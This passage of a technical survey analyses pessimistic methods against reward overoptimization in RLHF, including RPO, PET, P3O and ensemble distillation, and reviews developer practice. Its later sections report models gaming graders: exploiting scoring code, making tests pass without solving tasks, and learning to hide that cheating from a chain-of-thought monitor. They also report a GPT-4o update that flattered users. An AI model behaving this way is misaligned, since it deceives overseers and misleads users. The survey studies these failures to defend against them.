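$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_0\sim\mu}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating baseline responses. It appears because the adversary favours reward functions under which no policy beats the baseline by much, and the optimal policy for such a function often produces baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

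The first step is not always valid. Suppose the reference policy gives response A half the time and response B the other half, and also serves as the baseline. Two reward functions fit the data equally well. One scores A at 1 and B at −1, and the other reverses these scores. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy chosen before the reward function is known can guarantee only 0, by mixing A and B equally, whereas a policy chosen afterwards always gets 1.

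The two orders agree if the class also contains the average of the two functions, which scores both responses at 0. Even then, every policy is a best response to that average, including one that always gives A and could therefore get −1. The KL penalty leaves only one best response to each reward function. Here that is the equal mixture, which is the right answer.

### What the theorem covers

For $n$ comparisons and rewards between 0 and $R$, Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the max–min policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

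$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left[\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

for any comparison policy $\pi$ that the data cover. Here $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $C_\pi$ is Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient, which compares the error in $\pi$'s advantage over the baseline with the typical error on compared pairs. Both $\eta$ and $\beta$ must shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. The strict confidence set gave a bound proportional to $C_\pi$. Replacing it with a penalty squares the coefficient, because the developer sets $\eta$ without knowing the coverage.

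The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the class of reward functions contains the true reward. Swapping the maximum and minimum requires the class to be compact. It also requires that, for any weighted average of two reward functions in the class, the class contains a single reward function that is at least as good for the adversary under every policy. Linear rewards meet both requirements if the set of allowed weight vectors is convex and compact.

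Training in practice departs from these conditions in several ways. Averaging the outputs of two neural networks usually produces a function that no single network of the same size can represent, so the exchange is not justified. The loss also does not keep the policy's log-ratios within a range $R$, and the bound grows exponentially with $R$. The proof also requires the exact minimum, which gradient descent may not find.

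The theorem also doesn't give a usable $\eta$. With 60,000 comparisons and $\log(\mathcal N/\delta) = 100$, its formula gives 0.014 for $R=1$ and 0.000009 for $R=5$. Liu and colleagues chose 0.005 by comparing results on held-out data.

At that setting, the supervised term is weak for most of training. Let $m$ be the model's implied reward gap on a pair. The DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response with weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and the supervised loss adds $\eta\beta$. The supervised weight is 1% of the DPO weight at $m=0$ and equals it only at $m\approx5.3$, where the model gives the preferred response a 99.5% chance of winning. The supervised term therefore acts mostly on pairs that the model has already learned.

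### How well RPO works

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each. The first used UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and the second used a much smaller mixture of public comparisons. Training included imitating the preferred response in each pair. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's on 56% of 150 prompts for the first model and 54% for the second, but neither result is statistically significant. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, RPO's length-adjusted win rate was 23.3% for the first model, compared with 21.2% for DPO, and 15.5% for the second, compared with 15.4%.

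They also found that RPO kept the probability of preferred responses higher during training than DPO did, and they take this as evidence of less overoptimization. But RPO's supervised loss trains the model to raise that probability, so it would rise even if the answers got no better.

The ranking was reversed in a smaller test. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. Against human-written summaries, RPO won 34.0% of comparisons and DPO won 38.8%, and a second random seed gave a similar gap. They followed the original implementation of RPO, so RPO might have done better on this task with a different $\eta$.

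### Fine-tuning the reward model instead

Xu and colleagues apply the pessimism to the reward model and leave the policy free. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts from an ordinary fitted reward model and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 64 responses to a prompt from a base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw a response from a reference policy.
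3. Adjust the reward model to lower the first response's score relative to the second, while continuing to fit the human comparisons.

This is the same game between a policy and a reward function, except that the policy must be a best-of-n sampler. Selecting with $r$ itself gives best-of-n its highest possible average score under $r$, so the first step solves the inner maximization exactly without training. The fine-tuned reward model predicted the recorded preferences about as well as the original. Many reward functions evidently fit the comparisons equally well, and some are much harder to exploit.

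Xu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO against both reward models. The table gives win rates against human summaries, judged by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Fine-tuned with PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

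Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the one trained on PET's pessimistic reward did not. This effect is large, but PET barely improves on the usual method of combining an ordinary reward with a KL penalty. The PET policy beat the KL-penalized one in 57.2% of direct comparisons and roughly tied with DPO.

They also tested the methods on continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, with the same model supplying the labels and the final score. PET scored 98.3% in the main run, compared with 95.0% for DPO. However, PET averaged 96.1% over two seeds, so its second run must have scored about 93.9%, below DPO.

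The theorem for PET resembles the one for RPO without the KL term, but it applies only to best-of-n policies. With 64 samples, such a policy is at most about 3.2 nats from its base policy, so the theorem doesn't cover a PPO policy at 114 nats. The proof also assumes that the final reward model is the least favourable one for the final policy. In the example with A and B, the minimizing reward function gives both a score of 0, and a sampler that always broke the tie in favour of A would do badly under another plausible reward function. The KL penalty, which PET drops, would have prevented this.

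Some of PET's benefit may come from fine-tuning the reward model to prefer text sampled at a low temperature. The reference responses came from the same model as the candidates but at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7, which makes the text more predictable and perhaps better. PET improved best-of-16 sampling from 28.4% to 38.2%, even though the ordinary reward model showed no overoptimization there and its results kept improving or held steady up to 128 samples. Replacing the top-scoring candidate in the first step with a random one would test this explanation.

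### Whether divergence is the danger

The PET policy at 114 nats did slightly better than one at 9 nats, so a large KL divergence does not by itself make answers worse. At 114 nats, the chi-squared inequality's upper bound on the average error is at least $e^{57}$ times the reward model's error under the reference policy. A limit on divergence can guarantee a small error, but exceeding the limit does not mean the error is large.

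A policy can diverge far from the reference policy without writing anything unusual. If it always gives the same response $y$ to a prompt, its KL divergence is $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. For a 70-token summary in which the reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.2, the divergence is 113 nats, though the summary may be ordinary. Xu and colleagues do not report how much of the divergence came from lost variety, but lost variety could account for most of it.

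Divergence still matters when nothing else controls the reward model's errors, as the 7.2% win rate shows. The two unpenalized policies ended at different KL divergences from the reference, 114 and 193 nats, so the experiment doesn't compare the reward models at equal KL. The KL penalty hardly reduced performance on this task, since the best policy found without it was only slightly better. The result weakens the claim that every good policy is close to the reference, but it doesn't show that moving further away helps much.

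### Pessimism without a reward scale

All these methods assume that a reward function explains the labels, which rules out cyclic preferences. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It uses functions $p(y,y')$ that give the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, and keeps every such function whose loss on the comparisons is within a tolerance of the minimum. A policy's value is its lowest win rate across opposing policies and the preference functions that were kept.

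Taken literally, this form of pessimism favours answers that nobody has judged. Suppose answer 1 always beats answer 2, and nobody has compared either with answer 3. A policy that always gives answer 1 has a worst-case win rate of zero, because the opponent can give answer 3, which always wins under some plausible preference function. A policy that gives answers 1 and 3 half the time each guarantees a win rate of 25%, because it matches the opponent half the time whether the opponent gives answer 1 or answer 3, and a match counts as half a win. The pessimistic policy therefore gives answer 3 half the time, even though nothing is known about that answer.

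Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover. The opponent can no longer choose answer 3, and the best policy gives answer 1. If all the plausible preference functions agree to within $\varepsilon$ on average over pairs drawn from the data, the resulting policy's true win rate against any covered policy is at least

$$\frac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

where $C\ge1$ is the coverage limit. With $C=4$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 guarantees a win rate of 46%, but an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 guarantees only 10%.

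The practical algorithm, P3O, approximates this objective and alternates gradient steps for the policy and the preference model, so the guarantee for the exact solution doesn't apply to it. A simpler version, PRPO, uses a Bradley–Terry reward. Gupta and colleagues trained both for up to 20,000 steps on summarization and on helpful dialogue, with a prompted Gemini model as judge. Neither got worse with further training, and both outperformed tuned versions of DPO and REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient method), which needed strong KL penalties.

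A method with a learned preference model but no pessimism levelled off at a lower win rate on summaries. On dialogue it matched the pessimistic methods' win rate, but its answers were much longer and stranger. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of pessimism, although the algorithms also differ in other ways.

### Distilling a policy from several reward models

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) start from the flaw in DPO that Rafailov and colleagues also identified. The DPO loss lets probability move to text nobody has judged. They add that if no preferred response in the data also appears as a rejected one, the loss drives the probability of every rejected response to zero, however large $\beta$ is.

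Their remedy is *distillation*, which fits a reward model first, then trains the policy until its implied reward gap between two responses matches the reward model's gap. Because the reward model's scores are finite, matching their gaps does not push any probability to zero, even though the method involves no pessimism.

The pessimistic version maximizes the worst-case advantage over the reference policy across a small set of reward models. If $\pi_i$ is the optimal KL-penalized policy for reward model $r_i$, its advantage minus the penalty is

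$$J(\pi_i;r_i)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}};r_i)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

Fisch and colleagues conclude that the best worst-case policy is the $\pi_i$ with the smallest divergence on the right-hand side, where the reference policy is the first argument. This conclusion depends on exchanging the maximum and the minimum, and it fails for a finite set of reward models like the two in the example with A and B. At $\beta=1$, both candidate policies have a worst-case value of −1.09, while the reference policy, which is not a candidate, has a value of 0. Adding the average reward function to the set would make the conclusion hold in this example.

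Fisch and colleagues tested robustness to length bias. They relabelled summary comparisons with an oracle reward model, then selected 30,000 of them so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The ensemble had five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. The ensemble generally did best when shorter summaries won at least half the comparisons, a bias opposite to the oracle's. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

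Those ensemble members disagreed about length because the researchers had chosen their data to produce that disagreement. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run brought no gain. The method therefore helps most with a bias that the developer already suspects. On ordinary comparisons of helpful answers, DPO beat the starting policy 64.2% of the time, single-model distillation 65.6% and the pessimistic ensemble 65.8%, so most of the small improvement over DPO came from distillation without pessimism.

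Ahmed, Wang and Wang propose a version of DPO that optimizes for the worst-case reward in a set determined by the data. They show that fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model is enough to obtain this robust policy.

### Whether imitation would help anyway

A supervised loss on preferred responses could improve DPO even without pessimism. It trains the model further on good answers, and it constrains the absolute probabilities that the DPO loss leaves undetermined. Liu and colleagues note that other methods already included a similar term, without the theory based on pessimism.

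Their illustration has the same ambiguity. The data contain one comparison, in which response $a$ beat response $b$, and no judgement of $c$, the worst of the three. Any policy that never gives $b$ and sometimes gives $a$ minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives $c$ half the time. RPO always gives $a$, but a model that imitated $a$ and ignored the comparison would do the same.

Changing the baseline would separate some of these explanations. The theorem allows any baseline that the data cover, including the rejected responses. In the three-response example, the reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.005$, adding a supervised loss on $b$ yields a policy that gives $a$ 99.5% of the time, $b$ 0.5% and $c$ never. If RPO still helped on real data after such a change, practice at writing good answers could not be the main cause of its benefit. If it no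 longer helped, the derivation from the max–min problem would be a poor explanation of why the method works.

Liu and colleagues used only preferred responses in their main experiments. Fisch and colleagues came closer to this test by adding $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to the DPO loss. Up to a constant, that term is a supervised loss on the reference policy's responses, so the method is RPO with a different baseline. This method did no better than the distillation methods, including the one without pessimism.

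Even a successful test with rejected responses would not distinguish whether the supervised loss helps through pessimism or simply by fixing the absolute probabilities. To separate the two, a researcher could use a gold reward model to draw Bradley–Terry labels, train policies with and without the loss, and compute the advantage over the baseline implied by each policy's log-ratios. If the loss works through pessimism, the implied advantage should exceed the gold advantage by little or nothing, even for policies far from the data.

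## How far the theory shaped practice

OpenAI was already fine-tuning language models with a KL penalty in 2019, and Jin and colleagues published in 2020 their proof that pessimism is efficient. The practice therefore did not begin as an application of that proof, although several later methods do come from theorems about pessimism.

### The citation record

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2022 and discussed all four Goodhart variants at length, but they cited no work on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. The closest work they cited was Taylor's on quantilizers and Gleave and Irving's on uncertainty, both as ways to reduce overoptimization. They also related the problem to overfitting and to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a neural network.

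Zhu and colleagues made the connection the following year. They cite Jin, Rashidinejad, Xie and their colleagues for the principle of pessimism. They also cite the 2022 measurements, which came before their theory, as an observed case of the failure they prove.

Coste and colleagues, who tested ensembles later in 2023, cite neither Jin and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues. They credit the worst-case rule to two optimization textbooks. For the variance penalty they cite three practical algorithms: an uncertainty-weighted method for offline reinforcement learning, a method for imitating experts that penalizes disagreement within an ensemble, and MOPO. They still use the idea of a lower bound, arguing informally that the worst-case rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the reward. They don't estimate how often the bound holds.

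In 2026, Hahami and colleagues cited both Jin and Xie and observed that researchers typically present ensemble rules as heuristics. However, their derivation starts from an adversary that reweights the reward distribution subject to a penalty. It uses neither the coverage condition nor the valid margin of error that the 2020 proof depends on, so it shares the theory's general idea more than it relies on its results.

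Reference lists are imperfect evidence of influence. Researchers can absorb an idea from others without citing its source, and Coste and colleagues call their set-up "offline" RLHF, which may be a sign of this. The lists show which works researchers chose to credit, and in the early experiments those were works on practical algorithms.

### Why the KL penalty was there

The KL penalty is older than reward models for language. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to imitate melodies and then improved it with hand-written rules of music theory. They penalized KL divergence from the original network so that the new one would keep what it had learned from real music. They used no human comparisons, so the penalty was not a response to a shortage of labels.

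*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought the KL penalty into OpenAI's work on human feedback and gave several reasons for it. The penalty kept the outputs varied and stopped the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model was valid. In one task it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the original model to keep the text coherent.

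The concern about the reward model's valid range also motivates pessimism, but the 2019 work gave no reason to think that its KL penalty, at the weight it used, exceeded the reward model's error. OpenAI's summarization project justified its penalty in similar terms a year later, also without bounding the error.

Zhu and colleagues gave their pessimistic reading of InstructGPT's regularization after the fact. They write that their analysis "supplies a theoretical rationale" for the regularization, which they say keeps the policy within the coverage of the pre-trained dataset. But their theorem requires coverage by the comparison data, which may leave out kinds of text that are common in pre-training.

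Pessimism is only one interpretation of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues mention another, due to Korbak and colleagues, in which the initial policy is a Bayesian prior and reinforcement learning updates it. The exact solution of the penalized objective has this form, since it multiplies the initial policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Under this interpretation, the penalty would belong in the objective even if the reward model were perfect.

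### Derived, inherited or justified afterwards

Researchers designed some of the defences in this literature to satisfy a proof, took others from practical offline reinforcement learning, and found a theoretical interpretation for the rest after they were already in use.

| Defence | Origin | Relationship to the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Control of music and text models | Justified afterwards |
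| Worst-case rule | Robust optimization | Justified afterwards |
| Variance-penalty rule | MOPO and related algorithms | Inherited, with a new derivation in 2026 |
| Averaging reward-model weights | Work on merging networks | No lower bound |
| AdvPO | Confidence regions for linear rewards | Derived, with a dropped constant and a tuned radius |
| RPO and PET | Max–min objective | Derived, with approximations |
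| χPO and inference-time pessimism | Chi-squared error bound | Derived |

The inherited group owes more to theory than it appears to. Methods like MOPO usually base their penalty on ensemble disagreement, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the variance-penalty rule closely copies theirs. MOPO's developers had also proved that the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the simulator's error. Coste and colleagues borrowed the penalty but did not carry over this condition.

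The error in MOPO is also of a different kind, because its networks predict what the environment will do next, whereas for a language model only the reward is uncertain. Success in simulated robotics is therefore weak evidence that disagreement between reward models will track reward error.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that the free parameter $\lambda$ in the variance penalty may have compensated for badly calibrated ensembles. If the variance estimate is ten times too small, a researcher who tunes $\lambda$ by experiment can still get good results by choosing a value ten times larger. Setting $\lambda$ from theory removes that correction, so it requires better uncertainty estimates than tuning does.

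### What developers report using

Averaged reward models are the clearest case of adoption. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, among the techniques behind its reinforcement learning. The training also used feedback from running code and from correct answers to maths problems. But WARM discards the disagreement between the models, so Google adopted the noise reduction of ensembles without the pessimism. The report does not give the number of reward models averaged or a comparison with a single one.

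DeepSeek mostly limited its use of learned rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on rewards from rules that check answers and formats. Its developers avoided neural reward models for that stage because they had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have complicated the process. A later stage used preference rewards for general helpfulness. According to the fuller account in *Nature* that September, the developers used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, a form of early stopping, because they had observed that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

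Some developers have dropped the KL penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length is supposed to move far from where it started. This system, too, scored answers with rules.

The pessimistic reading explains when this is reasonable. The chi-squared inequality limits the grader's average error under a policy to its error under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows with the distance between the two policies. If the grader is a program that compares a final number with the right answer and never makes a mistake, its error under the reference policy is zero and distance does no harm. The argument fails for a grader with a rare flaw, such as a test suite that a model can switch off. The reference policy may almost never trigger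 the flaw, while a policy far from it may do so every time. In METR's tests, models exploited scoring code in this way.

OpenAI has reported monitoring for such exploits during training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, used one language model to read another's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. The monitor caught a model making tests pass without solving the task. When the researchers penalized the suspicious reasoning, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues describe a resulting "monitorability tax", under which developers accept weaker optimization of the reasoning to keep it readable. This defence looks for exploits directly, without using lower bounds, and depends on people fixing the grader afterwards.

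None of these accounts includes a margin of error for a reward model or shows how often a penalty exceeded the error it was meant to cover. They also omit most of the settings an outsider would need to check whether the theorems' conditions hold. Developers may use pessimistic methods without publishing them, but the practices they disclose are averaging, stopping early, replacing learned graders with programs where possible, and watching for cheating.

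The survey by Wang and colleagues gives pessimistic preference optimization only one sentence in its section on limiting optimization. Two other methods in that section address possible differences between the reference policy and the labelled data, which the KL penalty does not account for. BSPO keeps the policy near the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on, and DR-PO restarts generation from points taken from the preference data.

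### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

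Condition 2 of the preference theorems, that the labels reflect the true reward, most plainly failed. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. More ratings of the same kind, or an ensemble trained on them, would probably not have helped. Coverage was probably not the main problem, because flattering answers are common enough for users to have rated plenty of them.

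The evaluations had the same flaw. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

A pessimistic way of combining signals might have helped, though, because one of them was apparently sensitive to the fault. Suppose a plain answer scores 0 on both signals, and a flattering one scores −1 on the primary signal and 2 on user feedback. The flattering answer loses with a weighted score of −0.4 if the weights are 80% and 20%, but wins with 0.2 if they are 60% and 40%. The worst-case rule, which takes the minimum of the two signals, gives the flattering answer −1 and the plain one 0 whatever the weights, so it would have kept the plain answer.

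A drawback of this rule is that any one signal can block a change that scores better on the others. The signals would also need the same scale and zero point, which is harder to arrange for a safety score and a thumbs-up rate than for five copies of one reward model. OpenAI's account does not include the weights it used or how far training moved the model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the failure.

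### Collecting labels where the policy goes

The main alternative to using old labels cautiously is to collect new ones. Gao and colleagues say it is better to retrain the reward model periodically on fresh human feedback, and cite Anthropic's 2022 work, which did so roughly every week. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the same practice. Before each new round, its developers collected comparisons of the latest model's answers to keep the reward model accurate on the text it would score.

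*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online algorithms usually favour optimism over pessimism, because trying an uncertain option produces data about it. Suppose a reward model scores one answer at 1.0, give or take 0.2, and another at 0.8, give or take 0.9. A pessimist compares the lower bounds, 0.8 and −0.1, and picks the first answer, while an optimist compares the upper bounds, 1.2 and 1.7, and picks the second.

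A developer can do both, because the second answer is better to show a labeller and the first is safer to give a user. Developers can also use the uncertainty that sets the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method to choose which pairs to label next.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use uncertainty in two ways within one theory. For a fixed dataset, their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty. When new labels are available, it trains a main policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward, and a second policy that looks for responses whose advantage over the main policy's is most uncertain. Labellers then compare the two policies' responses. Exact uncertainty is as hard to compute for a neural network in this setting as in the offline case, so the practical version uses heuristics to make the second policy's responses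 differ from the main policy's.

Sampling new responses during training helps even without new preference labels. Song and colleagues proved that DPO can find the best policy only if the data cover everything the policy might write, whereas reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy needs coverage only of policies within the KL limit. This is because the samples let the algorithm measure and enforce the limit, which DPO's loss does not do for text outside the dataset. However, the new responses don't correct the reward model.

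New labels correct a fault in the reward model as long as the labellers can recognize it. They remedy extremal Goodhart better than any penalty discussed so far because they supply the missing information. In Gao and colleagues' model of iterated training, extra rounds reduce the loss they attribute to extremal Goodhart and leave the regressional part unchanged. The rollback shows the limit of this remedy. User ratings are new labels on the outputs of the model that developers want to improve, and in that case they made the reward worse.

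Using models instead of people as labellers makes it cheaper to stay up to date but adds another risk. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator which train on each other's output can come to share the same mistakes. They cite experiments in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and conclude that human preference data remain necessary as an outside check. Some researchers instead train the evaluator against the policy's exploits in a min–max game, which resembles the pessimistic objectives of the previous section.

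It is still unclear whether pessimism is worth using for the short time between batches of new labels. Coste and colleagues asked in 2023 whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model, but left the question to later work.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that caution in the offline stage can make the online stage worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three KL weights, then continued training each version against three small reward models on school maths problems. They measured damage by adding up the periods in which the proxy reward had risen further from its starting point than accuracy had. The total was 31 at the lowest weight, 43 at the middle one and 146 at the highest.

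This experiment does not establish the idea, though it is plausible, since a very cautious policy may explore too little to improve. With three settings, a perfect ordering in the predicted direction happens by chance one time in six, so the claimed significance below 5% cannot be right. The gap between proxy and accuracy was negative for most of training, and at the lowest weight it reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting reward close to zero. The setting with the highest offline weight also had a stronger penalty in the online stage, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

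The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a larger KL weight reduces the variety of the policy's outputs, but their proof sketch shows the opposite, and the measured entropy, a standard gauge of variety, was almost the same at all three weights.

### Would the defences have appeared anyway?

Practitioners adopted the KL penalty without the theory of pessimism, and they very probably would have adopted ensembles without it too. Machine-learning researchers were using ensembles to estimate uncertainty well before 2020, and Coste and colleagues needed only that practice, a textbook rule and MOPO's formula. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a fixed set of recorded conversations. They combined a KL penalty with the lowest of several value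 estimates, each computed with different parts of the network switched off. Both parts of the later remedy were therefore in use on language a year before the proof by Jin and colleagues.

The case for the theory's influence rests on how closely proofs and algorithms were linked in offline reinforcement learning. MOPO and conservative Q-learning were presented as optimizing lower bounds, and they made pessimism credible enough for others to borrow. Without any theory, the algorithms that Coste and colleagues credit might not have existed either. But practice could have done without the later work that established when pessimism is optimal and how little coverage it needs.

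The chi-squared methods, by contrast, take their main design choices directly from an error bound. They replace $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, or sample responses in proportion to how far their scores exceed a threshold, and nobody tuning DPO by trial and error would have had much reason to try either. Subtracting a baseline before taking a minimum over reward models also comes from an error bound, and the usual ensemble rules still omit it. These are the theory's most distinctive contributions to the design of defences, but in the accounts above no developer mentions using them.

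Theorists have begun to question how much explicit pessimism RLHF needs. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that an algorithm can use its fitted estimates directly, without an optimistic or pessimistic correction, when it optimizes the KL-penalized objective. The penalty already limits how much more likely any response can become. That limit is loose when the KL weight is small, and a policy can do well on the penalized objective without earning a high true reward. Still, the result gives developers who kept the KL penalty but left out other forms of pessimism a stronger justification than they had at the time.
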